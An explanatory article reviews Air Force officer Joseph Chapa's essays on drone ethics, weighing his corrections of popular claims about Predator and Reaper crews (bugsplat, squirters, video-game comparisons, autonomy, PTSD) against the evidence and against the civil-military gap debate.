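# Joseph Chapa on drone ethics and the gap between civilians and the military

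## Who is Joseph Chapa, and what debate was he answering?

Joseph Chapa was a US Air Force major when he published *“Drone Ethics” and the Civil-Military Gap* (2017) in June 2017 on War on the Rocks, a website for people who work on national security. He had flown the Predator drone and taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy. He argued that writers on drones had very few accounts from the people who fly them, so they relied on one another's work and spread false beliefs about the aircraft and their crews. He thought each repetition widened the divide between the military and the citizens it fights for, and drew readers away from harder questions about the use of force.

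The Air Force prefers the term "remotely piloted aircraft", or RPA, to the popular word "drone". An RPA has a human pilot who is not on board. Chapa uses both terms, nearly always to mean two armed types, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper.

### The author and his essays

When the 2017 essay came out, Chapa was about to leave the Academy for Oxford, where he completed a doctorate in philosophy. His official biography, Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, lists more than 1,400 hours as a pilot and instructor pilot. He later became the first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer of the Department of the Air Force. He retired from the service on October 1, 2026. That autumn, the hosts of a podcast on technology and ethics welcomed him as a new postdoctoral colleague in Prosthetic Gods' *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*.

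Six of his shorter pieces on remote warfare matter most here:

- 2014: CIMSEC's *Drones, Ethics, and The Indispensable Pilot*, for the Center for International Maritime Security, a think tank. Chapa complains that ethicists consider everyone involved in a drone war except the person flying.
- September–October 2014: *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and War in the Public Relations Domain* (2014), in the Air Force's *Air and Space Power Journal*. Here he names the shortage of reliable public information "the epistemic problem".
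- June 28, 2017: the War on the Rocks essay.
- March 9, 2018: *The Sunset of the Predator* (2018), also in War on the Rocks, on the day the Air Force retired the aircraft. He goes through what the Predator did over sixteen years and suggests that people misread it partly because no earlier type of aircraft did the same job.
- September 30, 2019: *The “Drone” Lexicon*, for E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars. The word "drone" had come to cover both a $650 quadcopter and a $100 million surveillance aircraft, and Chapa asks writers to say which kind they mean.
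- February 21, 2021: *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, from E-International Relations, a book chapter that draws on his 2019 interviews with 31 Reaper aircrew and support staff.

Chapa followed with a full-length book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, in 2022. His review *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (Chapa, 2025) discusses a book of the same name by Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman, who surveyed American and French citizens on whether they see drone warfare as legitimate.

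Chapa wrote all six pieces as a serving officer. By late 2014 he had served in two operational squadrons and a training unit, and had been a squadron's chief of weapons and tactics. According to E-International Relations' *Author profile*, many of his flying hours supported major US combat and humanitarian operations. The essays carry disclaimers that the views are his own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Air Force or the Defense Department.

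Despite the disclaimer, Chapa is not a neutral party. He is defending the reputation of colleagues, and the 2017 essay closes with praise for them. A reviewer for the National Defense University's press, NDU Press (2023), thought his later book often read as a defense of the crews' moral capacity. But Chapa also criticized his superiors in print, writing in 2017 that senior leaders had put security ahead of transparency and so kept the crews quiet.

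### How crews fly the Predator and the Reaper

A Reaper has a crew of two, joined by a mission coordinator when needed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a rated pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted crew member operates the sensors and weapons. The pilot is an officer. The enlisted member, called the sensor operator, runs the cameras and the laser that guides missiles and bombs to the target.

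Two crews usually handle each flight. One works at an airfield near the war and controls the aircraft only during take-off and landing, over a direct radio link. The other, in the continental United States, flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The Air Force calls this "remote split operations", and its main advantage is that far fewer people have to deploy.

*Rise of the Reaper*, a 2008 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a pilot's ground station with a stick and throttle much like those of an ordinary aircraft, a keyboard, and screens for typed chat with various levels of command. The pilot can also talk to troops half a world away. For years the Air Force hesitated over what to call the people who do this job. Chapa recounts that it began with "air vehicle operator" and only in 2009 created a career field with "pilot" in its title.

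In the 1990s the Air Force typically found a target with one aircraft and hit it with another, and lost time passing information between the two. Chapa explains that the Predator carried both the camera and the missile and could stay up for nearly 24 hours. That endurance made it useful, because a crew could watch a place and wait. This worked in skies that no enemy contested, but crews found during the 2003 invasion of Iraq that it worked badly in a sandstorm.

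The aircraft do several jobs, some of which involve no strikes. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Predator crews watched food distribution sites and supply roads. But the distinction that matters for the ethical debate is between supporting troops on the ground and killing chosen individuals in countries where the United States is not openly at war.

In close air support, aircraft help soldiers who are fighting nearby. A joint terminal attack controller, a specialist with the ground force, tells the crew what to hit and clears the shot. The Predator first did this in 2002, at the battle of Takur Ghar in Afghanistan. The controller there did not know at first that the aircraft was armed. Once he did, he had the crew fire their last missile at an enemy bunker, and the shooting from it stopped. The crew can also refuse to fire. One Reaper pilot whom Chapa interviewed for the E-International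 Relations chapter described a controller, disoriented and under fire, who gave his own side's position as the target. The crew noticed and corrected him. These are crews' stories about their own good judgment, and Chapa says he gathered them for perspective, not to support general conclusions.

Targeted killing outside a declared war zone is different because there may be no American soldiers nearby to protect. The first American Predator strike in Yemen came in 2002, and reports of strikes in Pakistan and Somalia followed. Chapa acknowledges in the same chapter that people also dispute whether the target of such a strike counts as a lawful combatant.

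In 2014, Chapa asked anyone writing about drones to specify the aircraft, the kind of mission, the government agency and the region. These details affect the moral argument. Some philosophers object to drones because they think a war without risk to one's own side is wrong, or too tempting. That objection does not apply in Afghanistan, where the soldiers the drone was covering could still die, but it has much more force in Yemen. Chapa anticipated this reply in a footnote, arguing that such strikes count in law as defense of Americans against al-Qaeda if they fall under the authorization that Congress passed in 2001. That settles, at most, a legal point, since it does not put anyone who takes part in the strike at risk.

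Chapa writes about military drone crews. His 2017 examples come from the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but much of what alarmed the public was happening elsewhere.

### The argument over drones, 2012 to 2017

When the Predator was retired, Whittle (2018) called it the first weapon that let its users stalk and kill a single person on the other side of the world without any risk to themselves. This frightened many people, who pictured "killer robots" and war as a video game.

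By the time Chapa wrote about drones, activists, academics, journalists and artists had already taken up the subject. Medea Benjamin, a founder of the antiwar group Code Pink, had published *Drone Warfare* in 2013. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps had written a book on drones together, and the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou and the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had each written one. Mark Bowden, who wrote *Black Hawk Down*, had written a long article for the *Atlantic*. Artists in Pakistan had laid a giant portrait of a child on the ground where drone crews might see it from above. Helen Mirren had starred in *Eye in the Sky*, a film about a drone strike, and Anne Hathaway had acted in a play about drones in New York.

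People then debated the film itself. E-International Relations' *Drone Warfare*, an index of the site's articles, lists two attacks on the film from the spring of 2016. Martin Coward offered four reasons to doubt that it gave any insight into targeted killing, and Alex Edney-Browne judged it much less accurate than its admirers claimed. Chapa had this sort of debate in mind when he complained that people had stopped discussing drones and were discussing what others said about them. His complaint is slightly unfair, since both critics were asking, as he was, whether the public was getting a true picture.

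The scholarly debate was more orderly. In the CIMSEC essay, Chapa follows Gregory Johnson of Princeton in sorting the arguments by whether they concern the wisdom, legality or morality of drones. The arguments about wisdom are over whether strikes work, or whether they create more terrorists than they kill by angering relatives and neighbors. The legal arguments are over whether American policy fits domestic and international law, and the government's secrecy makes them hard to settle. On morality, Bradley Strawser argued for remote weapons from the premise that leaders ought to reduce the risk to their own forces wherever they can. Kaag and Kreps argued that a state able to fight without risk will find it too easy to go to war (the "moral hazard" argument), and Chapa conceded that this was among the stronger arguments against the technology.

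Chapa entered this debate by insisting that it consider the drone operator. Killing someone they have watched closely, and who poses no threat to them, might do operators lasting psychological harm. He also pointed out that a country that fights from home makes its own bases attractive targets. An attack on an F-15E pilot asleep on a base in Afghanistan will probably hit other service members too, whereas an attack on a drone pilot asleep in her own house may kill her husband and children. Chapa admitted that the terrorist groups of the day might lack the means for such an attack, but replied that the next enemy might have them.

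Other officers were already making the complaint that Chapa would make in 2017. Fowler (2014), an Air Force lieutenant colonel who also taught at the Academy, argued that people blamed the aircraft for grievances that were really about policy. In Britain, Killeen and Jordan, a Royal Air Force wing commander and an academic, called the press and political debate poorly informed and urged openness from serving operators. Chapa went further by connecting the errors to a larger worry about the gap between civilians and the military.

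### What "civil-military gap" means

Americans have worried about this distance at least since the draft ended in 1973, and scholars have measured it in different ways. The standard work is *Soldiers and Civilians*, a 2001 collection edited by the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn. They saw no crisis but were concerned, chiefly about the growing share of Republicans among officers and a belief among officers that generals should insist on the right policy and not merely advise. The gap they described was largely one of values and politics. According to *The Military-Civilian Gap* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 64 percent of the officers in the survey behind the book were partisan Republicans, and the officers were more conservative than the "civilian elites" the researchers compared them with.

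James Mattis, a retired Marine general, and Kori Schake, a former defense official, returned to the question in 2016 with *Warriors & Citizens*. Task & Purpose's *We Asked Gen Mattis About Why Civilians Don’t Understand War* focuses on civilian ignorance and the harm that results when civilian leaders are out of touch with military life and wartime service.

The gap is also one of personal contact. About 2 million people serve on active duty, in the National Guard or in the reserves, out of some 230 million adult citizens and permanent residents, according to AP's *America's story intertwined with its military history, but a military-civilian disconnect persists* (2026). More than three quarters of Army recruits have a relative who served. In YouGov's May poll *Memorial Day* (2026), 33 percent of adult citizens said they personally knew a veteran of the war in Afghanistan, and 31 percent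 a veteran of Iraq. For Vietnam, which ended half a century ago and for which the country drafted young men, it was 48 percent. Among people under 30, only 19 percent knew someone who had served in Afghanistan.

Seck (2026), in *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, reported a Reagan Institute poll in which 41 percent of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in the military, down from 70 percent in 2018. How much people trust an institution need not match how well they know it, so this figure provides little evidence about Chapa's concern.

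Chapa never defines the gap, and the phrase appears only in the title of his 2017 essay. In the text he describes a "divide" between military practitioners and interested citizens and, near the end, a "chasm" between those who do the job and those who write about it. Most of the essay is about the second, which is narrower. The writers he criticizes are activists, bloggers and professors. He recommends that readers be skeptical, that writers check whether a claim is true as well as whether someone has already published it, and that crews talk more. All of this concerns knowledge, and none of it would change how officers vote or who enlists. The polls on civilians' contact with the military are only loosely relevant, since a person can have a cousin who fought in Afghanistan and still have no idea what a sensor operator does.

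Chapa did know a broader version of the argument. In late 2014 he reviewed a book by Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army colonel and professor at Boston University. Bacevich argued that the all-volunteer force had let Americans refuse to change how they lived, pay for their wars or fight in them, and that this left the government free to wage war as it liked. He wanted to bring back the draft because he thought people with nothing at stake would have no say in the country's wars.

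In his Air University Press review of Bacevich's *Breach of Trust*, Chapa criticized the book's rhetoric. He objected to the word "assassination" for President Obama's drone campaign because, in his view, it ignored the legal difference between assassination in peacetime and targeted killing in war. He also thought Bacevich had dismissed the worry that draftees would fight less well, and noted that skilled soldiers limit the collateral damage Bacevich deplored. He still recommended the book to everyone in uniform, because he thought volunteers have a "conditioned response" against conscription and should think the question through. He did not take a position on conscription himself, and he did not use the phrase "civil-military gap".

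The 2017 essay does not address Bacevich's problem. If Bacevich is right, a public that knew every fact about the Reaper would still have nothing to lose when its government sent one to war.

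## What does Chapa say the public and the press get wrong?

The errors Chapa lists range from misunderstanding two pieces of jargon to thinking that a Reaper is a kind of robot. He is right about most of the facts, but the critics' worry often still applies after his corrections.

Chapa was already collecting such errors in 2014, beginning with Mark Bowden's article in the *Atlantic*. Bowden described a 19-year-old "soldier" turned Predator "pilot" who fired a missile on his first mission after a colonel beside him remarked that troops on the ground were in trouble. Chapa answered that Air Force crews are airmen, not soldiers, and that an enlisted 19-year-old cannot be an Air Force pilot. Bowden had mixed up the two people in the ground station. Chapa added that the airman would have learned the controls in training, and he found the colonel's remark implausible because colonels tend to give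 direct orders in such moments.

### "Bugsplat"

Medea Benjamin wrote in *Drone Warfare* that the Defense Department had a computer program on which the dead appeared as blobs like squashed insects. She said this gave the program its name, "Bugsplat", which then became in-house slang for drone deaths. Chapa replied that the program drew the area a bomb's blast and fragments would hit, and showed no people at all. A 500-pound bomb makes a different pattern on a house than in an open field, with long rays where the blast escapes through an open door, shorter ones at the windows, and very little behind solid concrete. The program's drawing of this pattern looked like an insect on a windshield.

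Reporting from the weeks before the invasion of Iraq supports him. According to The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003), the program had been in service for two months and replaced drawing a circle around the target. Its blobs modeled the potential damage from a particular bomb dropped by a particular aircraft at a given altitude. If civilians were too close, planners could try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack. A run took five to ten minutes, while a review by the Virginia center that had developed the program took at least four hours. *US Military's Assassination Problem* (2008) reports that Marc Garlasco, then one of the Pentagon's leading analysts of air strikes, used Bugsplat during the invasion to limit collateral damage. The program was also not specific to drones, since the war plan it served called for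 about 500 Air Force planes and the aircraft of five carriers.

Benjamin's wording is so close to the newspaper's that she, or someone she relied on, probably took it from this story. Military.com's *"Bugsplat" Predicts Bombs' Impact* (2003) credited the story to the *Washington Post*. The newspaper compared blobs representing damage to squashed insects, but Benjamin's book applies the comparison to the dead.

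Two of Chapa's supporting facts need qualifying. He writes that the software's purpose was always to reduce civilian casualties, but officials told reporters in 2003 that it could also sometimes embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have with cruder estimates. This makes sense, because a circle overstates the danger in some directions, and a planner who knows that can use more explosive. He also stresses that the program got a new name in 2003, FAST-CD, for "Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage". It did, but The Seattle Times reported that people still commonly called it Bugsplat.

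The origin of the name is a separate matter from whether anyone used it for people they had killed. Press claims that they did are easy to find, and they disagree about who said it and what it meant:

- Michael Hastings wrote in *Rolling Stone* in April 2012, in an article that Common Dreams reprinted as *The Rise of the Killer Drones* (2012), that it was military slang for a man killed by a drone. The blogger Chris Floyd quoted the line.
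- A September 2012 article from Common Dreams (2012) attributed the word to the CIA.
- Shackle (2012), in *Drones and the "bugsplats" they cause*, put it in the headline of a piece about Pakistani civilians.
- Randle (2013), in *Low-Flying Drones*, a blog post for the *London Review of Books*, attributed it to drone operators.
- Hugh Gusterson, in *Drone* (2016), wrote that a strike that kills many civilians causes "heavy bugsplat". His note leads to a newspaper column from January 1, 2012.

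Randle names no operator who used the word, and Gusterson's evidence comes from a columnist. Hastings gave the word an origin unrelated to software, saying that a body on grainy video looks like a crushed insect. The artists behind the giant portrait in Pakistan began their explanation with the same words as his, so they probably got it from *Rolling Stone* and not from Benjamin. Chapa blames Benjamin's book and interviews for spreading the story, but she cannot have been the only source.

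Testimony from crews would be better evidence, but the available testimony is about coarse talk in general. Michael Haas, who had worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, remembered the operators of one squadron constantly bragging about people they had killed in Pakistan, according to *Achtung Achtung the Drones Are Coming* (2016). According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, insiders call a person they are hunting an "objective". So the claim that crews call the dead "bugsplat" is unproven, and Chapa's account of the software cannot disprove it. As a former Predator pilot, he could have told readers whether he ever heard colleagues use the word that way. He writes only that military attitudes toward the enemy deserve discussion, and that a false etymology is a bad place to begin.

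### "Squirters"

Benjamin also wrote that "squirters" was slang for people running from an attack. Chapa accepts that meaning and objects only to calling the word slang. He traced the false part, which came later.

Randle's post is mostly about a 2011 strike on a meeting of elders in Datta Khel, Pakistan, and draws on his interview with a relative of one of the dead. In a parenthesis, he says the military calls people who escape "squirters" because it assumes they urinate in terror. He gives no source. Three years later Gusterson repeated this as fact, citing only Randle's post.

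Chapa says the word "squirter" comes from how people look on an infrared camera as they run out of a building, like water from a pinprick in a balloon. He also quotes an Air Force list that officially defines SQUIRTER as "a ground-borne object of interest departing the objective area". The term is one of the brevity codes that crews use on the radio. According to *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, these codes are meant only to shorten messages, not to conceal them. When several aircraft are over one target, a crew can announce in a few words that it will follow anyone who leaves. Chapa adds that the term is not confined to drones or even to the Air Force.

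The official definition establishes what the word means and shows that drone crews did not invent it as a private joke, but it does not explain why someone chose that word. Chapa and Randle give the only accounts of its origin, and they conflict. Chapa's is more credible because he did the job, while Randle never gave a source. Gusterson does not appear to have replied.

Chapa is less fair to Gusterson on "bugsplat". He portrays Gusterson as following Benjamin, but Gusterson correctly describes the software as a program that calculates the likely destruction from different missiles and angles of attack. A critic of military language could also have done more with the official definition of "squirter" than with the story about urine, since the definition uses the strange term "object of interest" for a frightened person running out of a building.

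### The video-game comparison

Bowden likened remote killing to the game *Call of Duty*. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a human rights fellow at Yale, imagined an 18-year-old "basically playing video games" in a Nevada bunker. In 2014 Chapa called this a faulty analogy, since two things that are alike in one way need not be alike in others. A crew does sit in a dark, air-conditioned room with screens and headsets, and feels none of the physical strain of flight, but that does not mean the crew takes killing as lightly as a player does.

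He admitted that this reply might be weak, because crews may in fact be detached. So he compared them with a radar approach controller at Boston's Logan airport, who also works in the dark with screens and a headset. If the controller causes two Boeing 737s to collide, more than 250 people will probably die, more than in any drone strike, yet nobody writes articles accusing controllers of treating their work as a game. His second example was the general who commands the whole air campaign from a similar room.

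The example of the controller shows that screens and a dark room do not by themselves make people forget that the lives on the screen are real. This is a good answer to critics who base their argument on the crews' physical surroundings, but it does not show that drone crews care about the people they watch. A controller's job is to keep people alive, while a Reaper crew sometimes has to kill them, and detachment could be a way of coping with that. The general is a closer match because he is responsible for attacks, but a critic of air power could say that he is detached too.

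Chapa also left out some real similarities between flying drones and playing video games. Transnational Institute's *Drones Robot Imperium* (2016) includes the claim that the controls sometimes mimic those of a PlayStation. Gusterson quotes a squadron commander who found that pilots raised on video games watch four screens at once, while older pilots like himself go through them one at a time. But these similarities concern equipment and skill, not the attitude that pilots were accused of having.

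Better evidence on attitude comes from Blair and House (2017), in *Avengers in Wrath*. Dave Blair flew gunships in Iraq before he flew Predators, and Karen House counseled Predator and Reaper crews. Both were surprised that many crews seemed to connect more deeply with the killing despite the distance. They attribute this to how clearly and how long a crew sees the target. An artillery soldier fires at a square on a map, while a Reaper crew may watch a man for weeks as he runs errands, goes to the market and spends time with his children. In one case they learned of from Chapa, a pilot who was also a parent waited hours for a target to walk far enough away from his child. After the strike, the child came back and began to put the pieces of his father into human shape, and the pilot asked for another crew to relieve him.

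Blair and House call this case extreme but say similar experiences are common. They are also insiders with reasons to want the public to respect the crews, and Haas's memory of the bragging squadron counts against their claim. Crews evidently differ, so the comparison with gamers doesn't describe all of them, and nobody has shown how many it fits.

### "Robotic" and "semi-autonomous"

Both scholars and activists describe the Predator and the Reaper as robots or as partly autonomous weapons. In his E-International Relations chapter, Chapa lists six works that do so, including Kaag and Kreps's book. He answered in 2017 that no part of releasing a weapon is automated, and that the autopilot is rudimentary by the standards of modern aircraft. Blair (2016) agrees in *A Categorical Error*, where he considers the F-22 and F-35, fighters with a pilot on board, far more automated and describes the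 Predator as little more than a motorized glider with a data link, a camera and a missile.

Gusterson explains that if the satellite link fails, a drone flies in a circle on its own until the link returns, and in the worst case it is supposed to go back to its base. "Semi-autonomous" is therefore a defensible description of the flying, but it is misleading about the killing, which is the subject of most of the ethical literature.

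In the chapter, Chapa also proposes the term "phronetic distance" for the distance between the battlefield and the point where someone applies human judgment. The term comes from *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Phronetic distance concerns the effect the crew can have on the war, unlike physical distance, which is measured in miles, and psychological distance, which concerns how the war affects the crew.

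His main example is the 1998 attempt to kill Osama bin Laden. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies, a Navy ship in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at a site near Khost, Afghanistan, about 500 miles away. Bin Laden had planned to go there, but on the road he let his companions choose between Khost and Kabul, and they chose Kabul. The officer who launched the missiles could not have known this, and could not have redirected them if he had. All the human judgment in the attack came before the launch. In the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden, the team was on the spot and could change its plans. When the first helicopter came down hard inside the compound, the second pilot decided to land outside.

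A Reaper crew is much farther away than the ship was, but it can watch the target and hold fire until the last moment. Chapa concludes that "robotic" suits the cruise missile better than the Reaper. He does not equate the crew with soldiers on the ground, and quotes General Stanley McChrystal's warning that people who look at a flat screen think they know what is going on when they do not. He thinks Reaper crews are most like crews in ordinary aircraft. One of the pilots he interviewed had earlier flown a crewed surveillance plane over Afghanistan, where he watched two people who analysts thought were planting a bomb under a road. His crew was unconvinced and repeatedly stalled the preparations for a strike. The two turned out to be children pulling sticks out of a drain. The pilot told Chapa that stopping a strike was even easier in the Reaper, because he controlled the weapon himself.

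It is harder to establish how often crews use this power. Chapa relies partly on a study by Joseph Campo, an Air Force colonel who interviewed more than 100 Predator and Reaper aircrew, mainly about psychological effects. When Campo asked about times they had intervened to stop or delay a strike, 22 people gave accounts. In each account, the crew had orders to strike but felt that something was wrong, so they looked further and then recommended or demanded another course. All 22 firmly believed that obeying would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or other collateral damage. A Reaper pilot also told Chapa about three strikes that he thought would have been legal but was not comfortable with. He objected each time, and the controller on the ground held off.

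These accounts count against the philosopher Robert Sparrow's prediction that operators in no danger would be more inclined to follow orders from far away, and to wait for them. They show that some crews refuse orders, but not how often, because they leave out the strikes in which a crew had doubts and fired anyway, or had no doubts and was wrong. People also remember their good decisions more readily than their bad ones, and may prefer to tell a colonel about the good ones. Because these strikes did not go ahead as ordered, nobody can check what would have happened if they had.

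The crew's superiors receive the same video. Gusterson quotes the analyst Peter Singer, who found that generals increasingly want to watch for themselves and decide which bomb to use. Matt Martin, a Predator pilot, recalled that two of his crew followed a boat on the Tigris to a weapons cache, then had to wait while an army brigade looked at the pictures. By the time the brigade had finished, the men they were watching were leaving. Human judgment was close to the battlefield in Chapa's sense, but the brigade was exercising it instead of the crew. Chapa acknowledges that a crew's freedom depends on doctrine, training and commanders as well as on cameras, and many of the people he interviewed expected their commanders to support them, especially when they decided not to fire. He closes by warning that militaries that bring artificial intelligence into targeting risk losing the judgment that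 has stopped mistaken strikes.

In *The "Drone" Lexicon*, Chapa advises writers to distinguish drones by function, such as watching or striking, and by cost, which roughly tracks technical sophistication. He also wants them to treat each drone as a "techno-social system" by asking how much control the human has and how well trained that person is. In Yemen, for example, the American Reaper and the Chinese-made Wing Loong II, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fly there, are similar in function and cost, but outsiders know little about whether a Wing Loong pilot has the authority to call off a strike. The Houthis' Qasef-1 follows preset coordinates and crashes into its target, so Chapa would call it a cruise missile. In 2016, Blair had wanted to go further and group military aircraft by mission, which would put the Reaper with the AC-130 gunship, a crewed aircraft that also circles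 over a target for hours.

In his 2025 review of Lushenko and Raman's book on the legitimacy of drone warfare, Chapa faulted them for not adequately defining "drone warfare" or "legitimate".

### Post-traumatic stress

After about an hour of questions from Air Force Academy cadets, a Reaper pilot asked Chapa why everyone wanted to know about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Chapa thinks the question of whether drone pilots suffer from it is easy to answer. He writes that they do, at rates similar to those of airmen who operate other major weapons systems. He is more interested in how this discovery changed the public's view of the crews and its sympathy for them, but he leaves that question open.

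He gives no rate for either group, so the easy answer is hard to check. A fair comparison would need to measure both groups in the same way. A questionnaire about symptoms and a count of medical diagnoses can give very different results, and pilots who fear losing permission to fly have a reason to avoid the doctor. The comparison would also need to separate pilots from sensor operators, and crews who kill from crews who mostly watch. Air Force researchers led by Wayne Chappelle have studied distress in these crews since at least 2010. Chapa cites them in the E-International Relations chapter, but for a different point, that crews can feel the effects of killing as if they had been much closer.

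If he is right that the rates are similar, something other than danger must be harming the drone crews, because a pilot in Nevada has no reason to fear being shot down. The obvious candidates are the killing and the watching, as Chapa feared in 2014.

Researchers use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something they believe is wrong. Blair and House's theory is about much the same thing, though they do not use the term in setting it out. They observed that a strike harmed the crew less when the crew knew why the man was a target and agreed with the decision. Crews found it easier to kill some Islamic State targets, who had raped and murdered captives, the more they learned about them. But Blair and House think the death of an enemy who is merely fighting for his country becomes harder to bear the better one knows him.

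They offer no rates, and they were writing about crews they had served with and wanted to protect. If they are right, though, two crews who have watched the same number of deaths may fare quite differently, depending on what each crew believed about the people it killed. Comparing the average PTSD rates of drone crews and other airmen would not show this.

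## Why does he think the errors persist, and would more testimony from crews correct them?

In 2014 Chapa blamed the errors first on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, whose publicity he thought was far better than Washington's. By 2017 his explanation no longer included them, and he blamed writers who copied one another and commanders who kept their crews quiet. He hoped crews would talk more, but some already had, and what they said did not always support his case.

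### The "epistemic problem"

In the 2014 article, Chapa argued that well-meaning people could not form an informed opinion about RPA operations because so little reliable information reached them. He attributed this to the enemy's effective publicity campaign against the aircraft, the United States' poor campaign in their favor, and the secrecy of much of the remaining information.

Chapa set out three views of the hostile publicity. The mildest is that foreign outlets such as Al Jazeera slant their coverage out of cultural sympathy, much as American ones do, with no campaign behind it. Daniel Byman of Georgetown thought that militants and the Pakistani government doctored casualty figures, and that militants sometimes sealed off strike sites and admitted only friendly reporters. Audrey Kurth Cronin went furthest, arguing that al-Qaeda used the strikes to portray Americans as immoral bullies.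 Chapa found her view the most plausible. Al-Qaeda had its own media branch, and in 2009 the Taliban persuaded people in Kandahar that an American air strike had caused an explosion that actually came from a Taliban bomb.

These examples show that the enemy made propaganda, but not that it shaped American opinion. Chapa cites a 2012 international poll in which most respondents strongly opposed the strikes, and a Yale fellow who wrote that he was against drones "essentially by reflex". The respondents and the fellow could have reached that view without al-Qaeda's help. The mistakes Chapa spent the most time correcting, then and later, came from an American journalist, an American activist and a blogger for a London literary magazine.

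He wrote that the enemy's publicity and the classification rules were "constants", and that his government could change only its own publicity. He wanted the military to publicize what was already unclassified, such as what the weapons can do and parts of the rules that crews follow to tell civilians from fighters, but not to declassify anything for the sake of public relations. That would have added little to the argument over Pakistan and Yemen, where the public most wanted to know whom the government was killing and why.

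Chapa's opening example was Mark Bowden's 19-year-old "pilot", whose rank and job Bowden had got wrong. Chapa took this as proof that even a distinguished author makes mistakes when information is scarce. But Bowden had interviewed the young man. His article, which the USC Center on Public Diplomacy reposted as *The Killing Machines*, quotes the young man as saying that his whole body shook after the strike, and that he hardly felt he deserved to be safe while the marines he was protecting were in danger. Bowden also spoke to a "Major Dan", who had flown Reapers for more than 2,000 hours and disdained the idea that crews are detached gamers.

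So Bowden had what Chapa says writers lack, but he still mistook an enlisted airman, probably the sensor operator, for a pilot. He repeated the mistake in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *How Drones Fundamentally Alter The Nature Of Conflict* (2013). A routine check of who can be an Air Force pilot would have caught it. Where Bowden relied on the crews' own words about how it feels to kill from a distance, his account was much like Chapa's.

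### Writers who cite writers

In 2017, Chapa described scholars citing one another in chains that ended with a crew member's interview or memoir or, at worst, with the first scholar again. He thought writers had stretched a few such accounts into whole books by relying on openly polemical writing as if it were even-handed journalism. He also blamed senior military leaders for letting worries about security silence the crews. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that secrecy was a constant, unless he meant that commanders were more cautious than the rules required.

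Chapa is right that writers repeat claims without going back to the source, though none of his 2017 examples is circular. The false story about "squirters", for instance, went in one direction, from a blog post into Gusterson's book. Chapa had made the same mistake himself. In his 2014 article he quoted Bowden as saying that killing from 3,000 miles away is like *Call of Duty*, but Bowden was quoting John Yoo, a law professor who had advised the Bush administration. Yoo was talking about the American public, not crews. He said drone strikes troubled Americans so little because nobody at home sees any pictures, remains or debris.

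Jevglevskaja and Galliott later credited the line correctly to Yoo in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019), but mistakenly presented it as a claim about how operators think. They wrote the article to correct popular images of drone crews.

Chapa traced a worse error in his 2025 review of Lushenko and Raman's book. They wrote that, according to research, each civilian death in a badly executed strike can create twenty terrorists. Having estimated that tighter rules under President Obama saved 284 civilians in Pakistan, they concluded that the rules had also kept up to 6,000 people from becoming radicals. Their source for the ratio was a peer-reviewed paper by Thomas Gregory, but Gregory had not made the claim. He had reproduced a PowerPoint slide by a US Army colonel in Afghanistan. Under the words "Insurgent math", the slide showed one civilian subtracted and twenty insurgents added.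 It gave no method, and it concerned insurgents in Afghanistan, not terrorists in Pakistan.

The bad number in this case came from inside the military. If the colonel had given it in an interview instead of a slide show, it would have been a first-hand account, but no more reliable.

### An aircraft with no obvious predecessor

In March 2018, Chapa explained the errors without blaming anyone. He called the Predator an "ontological orphan", meaning that people had no familiar kind of aircraft to understand it by. Anyone who wants to know what an F-22 fighter is for can start with the F-15. The Predator's missile came from attack helicopters, and its cameras and laser came from gunships. But he thought that even someone who knew all about helicopters, gunships and earlier drones would not understand the Predator's purpose, which was to watch a place for most of a day and strike at the right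 moment. Soldiers had the same trouble. At Takur Ghar, even the specialist directing the air strikes had not known that the Predator was armed.

Chapa's 2018 essay is in tension with what he wrote the summer before. In 2017 he suspected that the true story would turn out to be "more like traditional airpower and less like a revolution", but in 2018 he put the Predator alongside the Wright brothers' airplane and the intercontinental ballistic missile. Dave Blair's proposal to group the Reaper with the AC-130 gunship also suggests that the Reaper resembles an existing aircraft. Both of Chapa's essays could be right if most of the crew's work is familiar and only the combination of watching for long periods and striking is new.

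The lack of a predecessor may explain why people used the word "robot", but it cannot explain why a scholar printed an unsourced story about urine.

By 2025, Chapa had turned the point about categories into a question for researchers: "compared to what?" Lushenko and Raman surveyed people on whether various drone strikes were legitimate. Even their control group read about a drone strike, so the survey could not show whether people judge drones differently from other aircraft.

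### Would it help if crews talked more?

The 2017 essay ends with three remedies. Chapa wanted readers to be skeptical, because he had "yet to read the book that gets it right". He wanted writers to check that a claim was accurate, not just well cited, and to resist stories that merely confirmed what they already thought. And he wanted crews to speak for themselves. Fighter pilots, Navy SEALs and generals had published many war stories, but he could nearly count on one hand the people from Predator and Reaper units who had told theirs, even though the Air Force had more pilot posts in those units than for any other aircraft. The first two remedies depend heavily on the third, because readers and writers need something to check claims against.

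Jevglevskaja and Galliott tested what the existing accounts could support, with funding from the Air Force's research office. They compared popular images of the job with what American and British operators had said publicly in books, opinion pieces, interviews and documentaries. Their list of documentaries includes *Eye in the Sky*, apparently the fictional film starring Helen Mirren. They found three book-length accounts, two by former Predator pilots Matt Martin and Mark McCurley, and one by Brett Velicovich, who had used drones to track targets for special forces but was not a pilot.

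The testimony supported each popular image and also contradicted it:

| Popular image | Testimony for it | Testimony against it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is like a video game | One operator compared it to playing the same level of the same game every day for four years | Major Bryan Callahan, who used to fly F-16s, said it was "nowhere near a video game" |
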